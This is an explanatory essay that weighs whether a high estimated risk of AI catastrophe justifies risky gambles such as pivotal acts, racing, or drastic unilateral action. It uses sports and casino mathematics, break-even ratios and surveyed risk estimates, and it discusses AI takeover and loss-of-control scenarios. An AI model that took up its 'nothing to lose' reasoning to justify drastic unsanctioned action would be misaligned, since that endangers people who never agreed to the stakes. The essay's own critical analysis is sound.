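# Whether a high baseline risk of AI catastrophe justifies high-variance gambles

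## The argument for gambling when the default looks catastrophic

The argument for high-variance gambles holds that if advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe anyway, people should prefer a risky plan with some chance of a very good result to a cautious plan that will almost surely fail.

An AI catastrophe, in this debate, means that advanced AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. People mostly fear superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. The difficulty is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned superintelligence could outplan everyone who tried to correct it. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the pessimistic position at length. MIRI's research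 scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

Some people inside the AI companies share the worry. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Coxon meant "gambling" as an accusation, but the argument for high-variance gambles is that gambling is sensible when the odds are bad enough.

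The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the proposed gamble and events run their expected course. That course includes whatever other people are going to do about the problem, which is easy to leave out. In *The Problem*, for example, MIRI calls extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not intervene to halt development, which is a conditional estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk at 90 percent without government intervention and 20 percent with it, and thinks intervention is as likely as not. Their baseline risk is then 55 percent rather than 90.

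The baseline risk can also be misread as fixed. In his notes on existential risk, the physicist Michael Nielsen complains that people at AI companies talk fatalistically about the "probability of doom", ignoring that their own choices can change it. Anyone arguing for a gamble has to avoid this mistake too, because the argument consists of comparing the baseline with the risk if somebody acted differently.

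A high-variance gamble is a plan whose possible results range widely, from much better than the default to as bad or worse. Suppose someone puts the baseline risk of catastrophe at 95 percent. They think a cautious plan, such as more alignment research and some regulation, would lower it to 94 percent. They also know of a risky plan that would save everyone one time in ten and kill everyone the other nine. The chance of survival is then 5 percent by default, 6 percent with the cautious plan and 10 percent with the risky one. On these invented numbers, the risky plan offers the best chance of survival, even though it will probably end in disaster.

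### The long pass and the last $5,000

People who find this reasoning natural usually learned it outside AI, commonly from sport. In *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, Skinner (2011) shows mathematically why a team that expects to lose should accept a wider spread of final scores, even if that lowers its average score, while a heavy favourite should play safe.

One of his examples comes from American football, where a team has a limited number of plays to move the ball far enough down the field. A run gains 3 yards and works 90 percent of the time. A short pass gains 10 yards and works 25 percent of the time. A "Hail Mary", a very long and desperate pass, gains 50 yards and works 2 percent of the time. The run is best on average, at 2.7 yards a play, and the Hail Mary is by far the worst, at 1 yard.

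With four plays and 50 yards to go, the team can't succeed with only runs or only short passes, because four runs gain at most 12 yards and four short passes at most 40. Four Hail Marys succeed at least once about 8 percent of the time. With only 9 yards to go, four runs are enough about 95 percent of the time, while the chance with four Hail Marys is still about 8 percent. As a rule of thumb, Skinner finds that the team should run when it needs less than about 2.8 yards per remaining play, throw the Hail Mary when it needs more than about 4.9, and throw the short pass in between.

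When a team has a threshold goal, a near miss is no better than any other miss, so its average result doesn't matter. Survival is also a threshold goal, so the same reasoning applies.

*Down by 30*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, suggests a psychological reason why people avoid such gambles. A football team that trails by 30 points with eight minutes left needs four touchdowns, and ordinary play will produce one, or two with a lot of luck. Completing a ten-yard pass feels like solid progress, even though the defence is happy to concede it. Throwing a deep pass feels futile, since it probably falls incomplete 95 percent of the time. The post suggests that coaches probably take the ten yards anyway, partly because losing by 14 looks less embarrassing than losing by 30.

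The author has no great objection to cautious play in most football games, because another game is coming and the star quarterback's knee is worth protecting. Playing purely to win makes sense only when nothing comes afterwards. In the comments, the author names AI as the exception, arguing that if the world is ending in about ten years, other considerations matter far less and it is time to "throw some deep passes since you're down by 30".

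The business version of the argument uses terms from the investor Paul Graham (2015), who calls a young company "default alive" if it would reach profitability on the money it has left, assuming constant expenses and revenue that keeps growing as it has over the last few months. A company that would not is "default dead". People who discuss AI now add the rule that a default-dead company should take wild bets, while a default-alive company should not stake a large part of its value on a gamble, even one that pays off on average.

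Graham's own advice differs somewhat from that rule. He tells a default-dead company to get off the bad trajectory, usually by hiring more slowly and fixing a product that customers find only moderately appealing. He discusses "kill-or-cure strategies", but says they suit venture capitalists, who own pieces of many companies and can tolerate losing most of them, whereas a founder has one company and wants "above all to survive".

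People illustrate the wilder rule with a story about FedEx. In its early days, the company failed to get a crucial loan. Its founder, Fred Smith, took its last $5,000 to Las Vegas, won $27,000 at blackjack and covered a $24,000 fuel bill, which kept the company flying for one more week. The American Bazaar quotes Roger Frock, the company's first general manager, who recalled asking Smith how he could do such a thing. Smith replied, "What difference does it make?", and explained that without money for fuel the planes could not have flown anyway.

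Smith was probably going to lose. Even in a perfectly fair game, no betting strategy has more than a 5 in 24 chance, or about 21 percent, of turning $5,000 into $24,000, and casino games are usually a little worse than fair. But if the company was certain to stop flying on Monday, a chance somewhat below 21 percent was still much better than none.

Forum users who discuss whether humanity is default-dead sometimes distinguish the species from its individual members. Some say that without advanced AI, humanity is default-alive and would probably last for many millennia, while each person now living is default-dead, because people age and die. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today might therefore think a well-aligned superintelligence that could cure ageing is worth gambling on, even if humanity faced no particular danger. The usual argument for gambling instead concerns humanity's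 survival, and its premise is that AI has already made humanity default-dead.

### The five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows. Each premise comes with what would have to be true for it to hold.

1. The default very probably ends in catastrophe. The baseline risk must still be high after counting everything that governments, companies and researchers will do without the gamble.
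2. Little or nothing is worse than that catastrophe. Extinction or permanent loss of control must lie at or near the bottom of the scale, so that a failed gamble could not produce something much worse.
3. Cautious plans barely change the odds. Research, regulation and diplomacy together must be unable to add more than a sliver to the chance of survival in the time that remains.
4. Some risky plan has a better chance. Someone must be able to point to a particular plan that beats both the default and the cautious plans, after allowing for the ways it could go wrong.
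5. Those who see this may act on it. Having the right estimate must be enough to permit a person, a company or a government to stake the lives of people who never agreed to it.

Conclusion: those who see this should take the risky plan.

A high baseline risk of catastrophe lowers the chance of survival that a gamble must offer to improve on doing nothing. If the baseline risk is 20 percent, the gamble must offer better than an 80 percent chance of survival, which hardly any desperate scheme could. If the risk is 95 percent, anything above 5 percent is an improvement, so a plan that would be insane at the lower baseline becomes worth considering. If the plan then fails, its defenders can say that it gave up only the 5 percent chance of survival that existed without it.

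Premise 2 is Smith's "what difference does it make?" in general form. It lets the gambler ignore how badly a plan might fail and consider only how likely it is to succeed, much as the football team can ignore the final margin.

In premise 3, cautious work is like the ten-yard pass, a safe play that gains too little to win. A defender of gambling can press this premise quite hard, because the complaint is partly about motives. Cautious work is respectable. It produces papers, meetings and a feeling of progress, and nobody gets blamed for a catastrophe that was coming anyway. If all of it together raises the chance of survival only from 5 percent to 6, the people doing it may be like the coach who would rather lose by 14 than gamble on winning.

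Premise 4 requires an actual plan in addition to the general principle. The football team has a list of plays with known success rates. Nobody has such a list for averting an AI catastrophe, so anyone who accepts the premise has to propose a plan and estimate its chance of success.

The sporting and business stories offer little evidence on premise 5, because they mostly take it for granted. A coach has the authority to call the play, and the players agreed to be there. Even so, Frock first reacted to the Las Vegas trip by objecting that Smith had taken "our last $5,000". A defender of gambling would reply that accepting the default also risks everyone's lives, and that nobody agreed to that either.

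### Three proposals, and the pessimists who refuse

People use the argument to support three kinds of proposal. The first is a pivotal act, a single decisive action, usually one that relies on advanced AI, that prevents others from causing an AI catastrophe. The second is racing to win, where a more careful developer tries to build dangerous AI first on the grounds that someone will build it anyway. The third is drastic action by an individual or a small group without waiting for anyone else's agreement.

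Each of these gambles depends more on some premises than others. A pivotal act depends heavily on premise 4, because somebody must have a decisive action available and carry it out successfully. Racing depends on premise 1, particularly the claim that the dangerous system will be built no matter who abstains. Acting alone depends mostly on premise 5.

People can accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion, as many with very high risk estimates do. The best-known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. On April 1, 2022, he published a post, ostensibly as a joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In the same post, he argued that desperate schemes usually do active harm.

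His later positions leave little room for any of the three proposals. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from April 2026, he argues that violence and other lawless action would not work, because stopping one company, researcher or country's data centre leaves the overall course unchanged. He wants a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware that trains and runs the most advanced AI. He makes no exception for a more careful company in the race. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* quotes him describing some of Anthropic's employees as "noticeably better than the pack" and adding that the law should treat all the companies the same way, which for him means shutting them all down.

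A milder refusal came from landfish (2022), a LessWrong user who found Yudkowsky's slogan depressing. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* borrows a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a losing player's "outs" are the draws that could still win the game. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage, works out which draws could win, and plays as if one of them will come. This sounds much like the long pass, but landfish denies that it licenses crazy or violent plans, most of which are "really dumb and unlikely to work", and says that a player with no outs should look for some instead of settling for the nearest bad plan. One commenter thought even this too encouraging, arguing that Magic players can know their outs but people facing AI do not, and that someone who plays to the few outs they can think of may wreck others they never noticed.

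## When a wider spread of outcomes raises the chance of survival

Someone weighing a gamble on AI has to estimate the chance of survival by default, s, and the chance of survival if somebody takes the gamble, g. If survival is all that counts, the gamble is right when g is greater than s and wrong when g is smaller.

This rule does not depend on the spread of outcomes. If survival scores 1 and catastrophe scores 0, a plan's average score is its chance of survival, p. Its variance, the standard measure of spread, is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent and shrinks towards zero at either end. Raising the chance of survival from 5 percent to 10 therefore increases the variance from about 0.05 to 0.09, while raising it from 50 percent to 95 reduces the variance from 0.25 to about 0.05. Both plans are worth taking because both make survival more likely.

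Averages of anything other than survival are also irrelevant to the choice. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) gives the example of a baseball team in the field that will lose if its opponents score even one run, which they have an 87 percent chance of doing. The team should accept a play that lets in more runs on average if it raises the chance of letting in none.

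A high baseline risk lowers the threshold that g must exceed, but it is not evidence that any plan exceeds it. Evidence that raises someone's estimate of the baseline risk from 80 percent to 95 percent is often bad news about the gamble too. Suppose the estimate rose because alignment turned out to be harder than they thought, and the gamble is to have a careful company build superintelligence first. That plan also needs alignment to work, so the same discovery that cut s from 20 percent to 5 percent might cut g from 15 percent to 3 percent, and the gamble would still be a mistake. Bad news about alignment favours only gambles that depend on alignment less than the default does.

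### The threshold model

Variance begins to matter when survival depends on some underlying quantity reaching a certain level. Suppose a single scale could measure the quality of the world's safety effort, including the research, the precautions and the luck. Nobody has such a scale, but imagining one makes the shape of the argument clear. Let the quality follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation σ, and let survival require a quality of at least T. Then

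P(survival) = 1 − Φ((T − m)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The fraction (T − m)/σ is the distance from the average effort to the bar, in standard deviations. The smaller it is, the better the chance of survival.

A larger σ moves the fraction towards zero. If m is below T, the fraction is positive, so it falls and the chance of survival rises. If m is above T, the fraction is negative, so it rises and the chance of survival falls.

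| Average quality | Survival with σ = 1 | Survival with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units below the bar | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 2 units below | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Level with the bar | 50% | 50% |
| 2 units above | 97.7% | 84.1% |

For an effort that is two units short, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises the chance of survival from 2.3 percent to 15.9 percent. Even if the gamble also lowers mean quality by one unit, leaving the effort three units short, the chance of survival is 6.7 percent, nearly three times the default. The advantage disappears once the gamble lowers mean quality by two units. But for an effort two units ahead, the same doubling cuts the chance of survival from 97.7 percent to 84.1 percent, which multiplies the risk of catastrophe by about seven.

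Widening the spread moves the chance of survival towards 50 percent, so it can never raise survival above that level by itself. In this model, doubling the spread would raise survival from 5 percent to about 21 percent if the baseline risk is 95 percent, but lower it from 80 percent to about 66 percent if the baseline risk is 20 percent.

The model also makes more precise the complaint that cautious plans barely change the odds. Cautious work raises m, while a gamble raises σ. *Another take on high variance strategies* (MacIver, 2014) compares the benefit of small, equal increases in each. Raising m shrinks the fraction (T − m)/σ at a rate of 1/σ, and raising σ shrinks it at a rate of (T − m)/σ². Raising σ therefore helps more when T − m is greater than σ, meaning that the effort is more than one standard deviation short of T. If outcomes follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a baseline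 risk above 84 percent.

For example, suppose an effort is two units short with σ = 1. Adding a tenth of a unit to the mean raises the chance of survival from 2.3 percent to 2.9, while adding a tenth to σ raises it to 3.5. If the effort is only half a unit short, survival starts at 30.9 percent, and the same steps raise it to 34.5 percent for the mean and 32.5 for the spread. The mathematics therefore gives some support to a pessimist who finds cautious work unrewarding. But MacIver compares steps of the same size without accounting for how hard each step is to achieve, and a unit of spread may be much harder to achieve than a unit of ordinary progress.

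In basketball, people can estimate how much a high-variance strategy lowers a team's average score, and the loss can be too large to justify the strategy even for a team that will probably lose. Skinner imagines a team that makes 50 percent of its two-point shots and 30 percent of its three-pointers, playing an opponent that makes 55 percent of its two-pointers. Switching entirely to three-pointers lowers the weaker team's average score by 10 percent and raises the variance by 90 percent. Skinner finds that the team should switch only when it trails by more than about 0.39 points for each possession left, which is roughly 8 points with 20 possessions to go. If the score is tied with 20 possessions left, the team should stick to two-pointers, because Skinner's formula gives it about a 38 percent chance of winning with them and 30 percent with three-pointers.

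Gambling also adds very little to the chance of survival when the average effort falls far short of what survival requires. If it is six units short with σ = 1, the chance of survival is about one in a billion. Doubling σ multiplies that chance by more than a million but raises it only to 0.13 percent. In this model, doubling σ helps most at a baseline risk of about 91 percent, where it raises the chance of survival from roughly 9 percent to 25 percent.

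Biologists have looked for the same pattern in foraging animals. In an early experiment described in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, Caraco and colleagues let yellow-eyed juncos, a small songbird, choose between a feeder with a steady amount of seed and one whose amount varied around the same average. The birds chose the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it. A more recent version of the theory, by Lim and colleagues, predicts that animals with very low or very high reserves will be indifferent to risk. The evidence from animals is mixed, according to *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, so the pattern is a better guide to what a starving animal should do than to what animals reliably do.

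For AI, the effect of a wider spread therefore depends heavily on whether the world is above or below the bar. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence, argues that people with very different estimates of doom often agree about how uncertain the future is but disagree about whether AI goes well or badly by default. Someone who thinks the world is equally likely to be two units below the bar or two units above it would gain nothing from doubling σ, because the higher chance of survival in the first case is exactly offset by the lower chance in the second.

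### Bold and timid play

The threshold model allows only one attempt. Often a player has several, and can choose between one large risk and many small ones. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed this choice in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. In their setting, as Shepp (2009) recalls it, you owe the mafia more money than you have, they will kill you if you don't repay it, and you have access to a casino.

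*How to Gamble If You Must*, an article by Siegrist named after the book, works through the simplest version. Each bet wins the amount staked with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p. A timid player bets one unit at a time until they reach the target or go broke. A bold player bets everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

Suppose you have 20 units and need 40. A bet on red at American roulette wins 18 times in 38. Bold play is a single bet of all 20 units, and it works 47.4 percent of the time. For a timid player who needs to double their money, the chance of success is

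1/(1 + (q/p)²⁰)

and since q/p is 20/18, the power comes to about 8.2 and the chance to 10.8 percent.

The difference comes from how much each player stakes in total. The casino keeps, on average, about 5 percent of every stake. The bold player stakes 20 units once, while the timid player stakes about 298 units, one at a time, before the game ends, and so pays the casino's percentage on nearly fifteen times as much.

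If the player instead wins 55 percent of the bets, bold play succeeds 55 percent of the time and unit bets succeed 98.2 percent of the time. Each small bet gains a little on average, and over a long series the gains usually add up before bad luck ruins the player.

Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are unfair, although other strategies can equal it. When the odds are fair or better and the casino sets a minimum bet, Siegrist shows that no strategy beats making the minimum bet every time. Fred Smith faced unfair odds in Las Vegas. He played blackjack, but if he had bet on red at roulette, bold play would have turned $5,000 into $24,000 about 18 percent of the time. Betting $1,000 at a time would have succeeded about 6 percent of the time, and betting $100 at a time about twice in a billion attempts.

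Skinner makes the same point about the length of a game. In his example from 2011, basketball's Minnesota Timberwolves had almost no chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers over seven games, but nearly an even chance of outscoring them in any given minute. An underdog wants fewer plays, because the better team is more likely to come out ahead as the number of plays grows.

A bold gamble helps, then, only if waiting makes survival less likely. For AI, that depends on whether each further year of development helps or hurts. If AI systems become more capable faster than researchers learn to align them, and more developers come within reach of building dangerous systems, each year lowers the chance of survival. If understanding, regulation and political will are growing faster than the danger, each year improves that chance, and someone who stakes everything today gives up the improvement.

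A high baseline risk doesn't by itself show that a wider spread of outcomes raises the chance of survival. Imagine a gambler who has 1 unit, needs 40 and wins 55 percent of the bets. If they bet one unit at a time, they go broke about 82 percent of the time. If they always bet everything they have, or just enough to reach 40, that rises to about 96 percent. Their baseline risk is high because they started with so little, but small bets are still their best chance. A person can likewise believe that AI will probably end in catastrophe, believe that every year of careful work improves the odds, and conclude that gambling is foolish.

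Even real time pressure doesn't always justify staking everything. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* considers a gambler whose debt to a loan shark grows with every bet, which gives them a reason to hurry. Chen, Shepp and Zame found that bold play is sometimes no longer the best strategy in this case. The gambler's odds are also fixed, whereas people facing AI risk can try to change theirs. MIRI wants a treaty that halts the most dangerous development, which would be an attempt to stop each year from being a losing bet.

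### When a losing hockey team should pull its goalie

Ice hockey is a real example with good data. Each team has five skaters and a goaltender, and a team that is losing late in a game may replace its goaltender with a sixth skater. This helps it score but leaves its own net empty. Coaches traditionally did this with about a minute left.

Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, used scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season to calculate when a trailing team should replace its goaltender with an extra attacker. With both goaltenders in place, each team had a 0.65 percent chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When a team pulled its goaltender, its own chance rose to 1.97 percent and its opponent's to 4.30 percent. Pulling the goaltender therefore worsens the team's expected goal difference, since the team becomes more than twice as likely to concede as to score.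 But a team that loses in normal time earns no points in the league standings, whatever the margin. A win earns two points, and Asness and Brown value a tie at the end of normal time at about one and a half, because the game then goes to overtime and even the loser gets a point.

Asness and Brown worked backwards from the end of the game, when the value of each possible score is known. With ten seconds left, either team might score or neither might, so the value of pulling the goaltender is the average of the values of those three outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The value of leaving the goaltender in is a similar average with different probabilities. The coach should choose the option with the higher value. They then repeated the calculation for each earlier ten-second step, back to the start of the game.

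A team that trails by one goal should pull its goaltender with 6 minutes and 10 seconds left, a team that trails by two with 13 minutes left, and a team that trails by three before the end of the second of the three periods. A team that followed these rules would gain about 0.05 points a game compared with never pulling the goaltender, or roughly 4 points over an 82-game season. Two teams that missed the playoffs that year would have made them with four more points.

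The advice holds even if the numbers are fairly far off. An earlier draft used scoring rates about 40 percent too low for both teams once the goaltender was off, and it put the right moment for a team down one goal at 5:40 from the end instead of 6:10. If a team's chance of scoring without its goaltender were a quarter lower than estimated, the right moment would still be about 4 minutes from the end. The coaches' habit of waiting until one minute is left would be roughly correct only if that chance were 60 percent lower, which is not far above the chance with the goaltender in place.

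Beaudoin and Swartz, in *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, also found coaches overcautious. They used a different method, simulating millions of games from 2007–08 data, and included penalties, which Asness and Brown left out. They estimated that bolder play would gain a team only 1 to 1.5 points a season. This is lower than Asness and Brown's estimate partly because they compared bolder play with what coaches were already doing, rather than with never pulling the goaltender.

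A gain of a point or two a season is hard to see in actual results because it is easily lost among the differences between good and bad teams. In *Does Pulling the Goalie Lead to a Playoff Appearance?*, Dunkleberger examined six NHL seasons and found no significant link between how often teams pulled the goaltender at the best time and how many points they won or whether they reached the playoffs. Scoring more goals did matter. These findings don't refute the calculation, but they do suggest that being good at hockey is worth much more than gambling well when behind.

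Coaches have moved partway towards the mathematicians' advice. According to *Analytics with Alison*, a column on the NHL's website, teams trailing by one goal pulled the goaltender with an average of 73 seconds left in 2013–14 and 97 seconds left in 2020–21. Lambert (2026), a former assistant coach, writes in *Coaches Room* that analytics now favours pulling the goaltender with two and a half minutes left. That is still much later than Asness and Brown recommend. They suspect that hockey coaches, like the football coaches who settle for a ten-yard pass, are protecting their reputations. Coaches may also know things that a model based on average scoring rates leaves out.

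*A Modification to Pull the Goalie*, by Zaman and Tan, extends the model to include the position of the puck. It assumes that a coach who pulls the goaltender can't reverse the decision for about a minute, until play next stops. A team that is one goal down should pull the goaltender with 9 minutes and 10 seconds left if play restarts near the opponent's net, but should wait until the last 10 seconds if play restarts near its own. The coach therefore can't decide based only on how far behind the team is. The gamble also makes sense earlier when it is easier to reverse. If the coach can reverse the decision after 20 seconds instead of a minute, the 9 minutes and 10 seconds becomes 15 minutes.

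The hockey study is about as strong as evidence for gambling when behind can get. Asness and Brown could count thousands of goals, but nobody can estimate g for AI that way. Also, a coach whose gamble fails loses only a game the team would probably have lost anyway, and the next game starts tied.

### Degrees of success, and rivals who respond

In all these models, an outcome is either a win or a loss, and every win is equally good. But futures in which humanity survives could differ greatly in value. Suppose the default offers a 10 percent chance of survival, and a gamble offers 15 percent but would leave a small group in permanent control of everyone else. If that future is worth half as much as survival by default, the gamble is worth 7.5 on a scale where the default is worth 10. It would need a survival chance above 20 percent to be better than the default. In general, if V is the value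 of surviving through the gamble and W the value of surviving by default, with catastrophe at zero, the rule g > s becomes gV > sW. Some catastrophes are also worse than others, and a gamble that could end in something worse than the default catastrophe needs a still higher g.

The models also hold the opponent's behaviour fixed. Skinner warns that a play usually works less well the more often a team uses it, because the defenders adjust. Beaudoin and Swartz note that if every hockey team pulled its goaltender at the best time, none would gain an advantage. In AI, rival companies and governments may speed up, retaliate or imitate when someone else takes a drastic step, so g should be the chance of survival after they have responded.

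Gambling is sometimes still good advice when a rival can respond. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* replaces the casino with a second gambler who also chooses how much to bet. It finds an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, in which the player with the worse odds plays boldly and the player with the better odds plays timidly. But in that game one player's loss is the other's gain, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill both.

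Suppose everyone has a 10 percent chance of survival by default, and one company has a gamble that would raise it to 30 percent. A rival company responds with a similar gamble that has the same chance of success, and the two outcomes are independent. If one company's success can't undo the other's failure, people survive only when both gambles work. That happens 9 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than if neither company had gambled.

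## How sure one must be about the baseline

The baseline risks in the examples so far were invented. Real estimates range from well under 1 percent to near certainty, and almost none measure exactly the risk that the argument for gambling depends on. Some assume that governments do nothing. Others count only extinction, not a permanent loss of control, and many have no date.

### What people estimate, and on what conditions

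A worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* shows how much the conditions matter. The group, which forecasts AI development, published the paper in August 2026 to suggest ways for the US government to slow the leading AI companies. The example starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the example, outside assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if the companies go at full speed, and at around 40 percent under a regime of safety cases that still keeps the United States ahead of China. A safety case is a company's argument, which outside auditors must find convincing, that its model will not cause harm or escape human control.

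A 75 percent risk spread evenly over 18 months is about 7 percent a month. The proposed limit is roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies, which would add up to a 40 percent risk in about 17 months.

The group offers these numbers only "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain how hard alignment is. It also admits that takeover is hard to date. One could say it has happened once a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only once a billion people are dead. Gan (2026) has already built a model of pauses on the 75 percent figure in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, while making clear that the figure is a judgment rather than a measurement.

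The 40 percent seems even less certain. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the same group's blog, that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects that companies under commercial pressure would carry on much as before, but with official approval. People also disagree about how far domestic policy could reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to think the right choices could make the risk very small without much help from other countries. Lifland and the AI Futures Project think making it that small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably a deal with China.

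Individual researchers and executives have given their own numerical estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports Neel Nanda's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amodei and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

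| Who | Estimate | Of what | Time span or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None quoted |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going "catastrophically wrong" for civilization | None quoted |
| Yoshua Bengio, in 2023 | 20% | AI turning out catastrophic | None quoted |
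| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute | About 50% | Everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI | No date |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (reportedly) | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Williams's number is the highest and the most conditional. It applies only if the reactions that a baseline has to include don't happen, so it is an upper limit on his baseline for those three years, unless he thinks regulation would make things worse.

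In the magazine essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) uses his number to convey that several of the most basic debates about AI safety remain open, and that people will probably not settle them until it is too late to change course. He says he isn't claiming precision. He wants a pause in development now. Other researchers avoid numbers altogether. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

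MIRI's near-certainty about extinction is also conditional. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, summarise its view as being that extinction follows if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. This leaves open how likely anyone is to build it.

AI researchers give much lower figures in surveys. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered a question about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Another question in the same survey assumed that AI comes to outperform humans at every task, and 38 percent of those who answered it put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or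 more.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also shows how much the estimate depends on who is asked. People at a public event about AI risk at Harvard answered an adapted version of the first question before the event began, and their average answer was 50.5 percent. The two groups' answers are not strictly comparable, because the Harvard audience had chosen to attend, AI had advanced a good deal since 2023, and the new wording asked about "unimpeded" development.

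Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can favour that policy at almost any estimate of the risk above a few percent.

The lowest estimates come from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated various risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median specialist put it at 3 percent. The institute ran a follow-up project in 2023 to find out why people disagreed so much about AI.

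### The break-even ratio

How much these disagreements matter depends on the gamble. Let d be the baseline risk. Think of each way the future might go by default as a possible world, so that a share d of the worlds are doomed and the rest are safe. The gamble would rescue some of the doomed worlds and ruin some of the safe ones. Let a be the share of doomed worlds that it rescues, and b the share of safe worlds that it ruins. The change in the chance of survival is then

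gain = d·a − (1 − d)·b

and the gamble is worth taking when

a/b > (1 − d)/d

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. At a baseline risk of 90 percent, there are nine doomed worlds for every safe one, so a plan breaks even if it is nine times as likely to ruin a safe world as to rescue a doomed one.

| Baseline risk d | a/b must exceed | Share of doomed worlds the gamble must rescue if it ruins half of the safe ones |
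|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 5.6% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 16.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 75% |
| 10% | 9 | Impossible |

The last row is impossible because the gamble would have to rescue more than 100 percent of the doomed worlds. At a baseline of 10 percent, a gamble that ruins more than one in nine safe worlds is a mistake even if it rescues every doomed world.

Suppose a plan would rescue 10 percent of doomed worlds (a) and ruin 50 percent of safe ones (b). It breaks even at a baseline of b/(a + b), or about 83 percent. Someone who puts the baseline at 90 percent should take the gamble, and expects to gain 4 percentage points of survival. At 75 percent the same plan loses 5 points, at 50 percent it loses 20, and at 10 percent it loses 44. None of the estimates in the table of named estimates is high enough to justify the plan, and neither is the baseline in the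 full-speed case of the AI Futures Project's example. Mistakenly taking the plan when the true baseline is 50 percent loses five times as much expected survival as mistakenly refusing it when the true baseline is 90 percent.

The required ratio is extremely sensitive to the baseline when the baseline is high. It falls ninefold as the baseline rises from 50 to 90 percent, and another elevenfold from 90 to 99. Most people can tell whether they feel 50 or 90 percent sure of something. It's doubtful that anyone can tell 90 from 99 the same way, particularly for an event that has never happened, yet someone considering a desperate gamble needs to know which it is.

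### Why humility alone doesn't settle it

If a and b are fixed, the gain is linear in d, so only the average of d matters. The objection that nobody knows d well enough to bet everyone's lives on it therefore fails as it stands.

Two people assess the same plan, with a at 10 percent and b at 50 percent. One is certain that the baseline is 90 percent. The other thinks it is equally likely to be 81 or 99 percent. The plan loses 1.4 points if the baseline is 81 percent and gains 9.4 if it is 99 percent, so the second person expects an average gain of 4 points, the same as the first. Being unsure of the baseline is therefore no reason to refuse the plan, as long as the average estimate stays the same.

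Allowing for error in a very high estimate usually lowers it, because an estimate of 95 percent can be at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high. Suppose someone's own reasoning leads to 95 percent, but they give a quarter of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent because clever people have considered the question and reached a different answer. Their average falls to about 71 percent, and the ratio that a gamble must beat rises nearly eightfold, from 0.05 to 0.40. A plan that looked comfortably worthwhile may no longer be.

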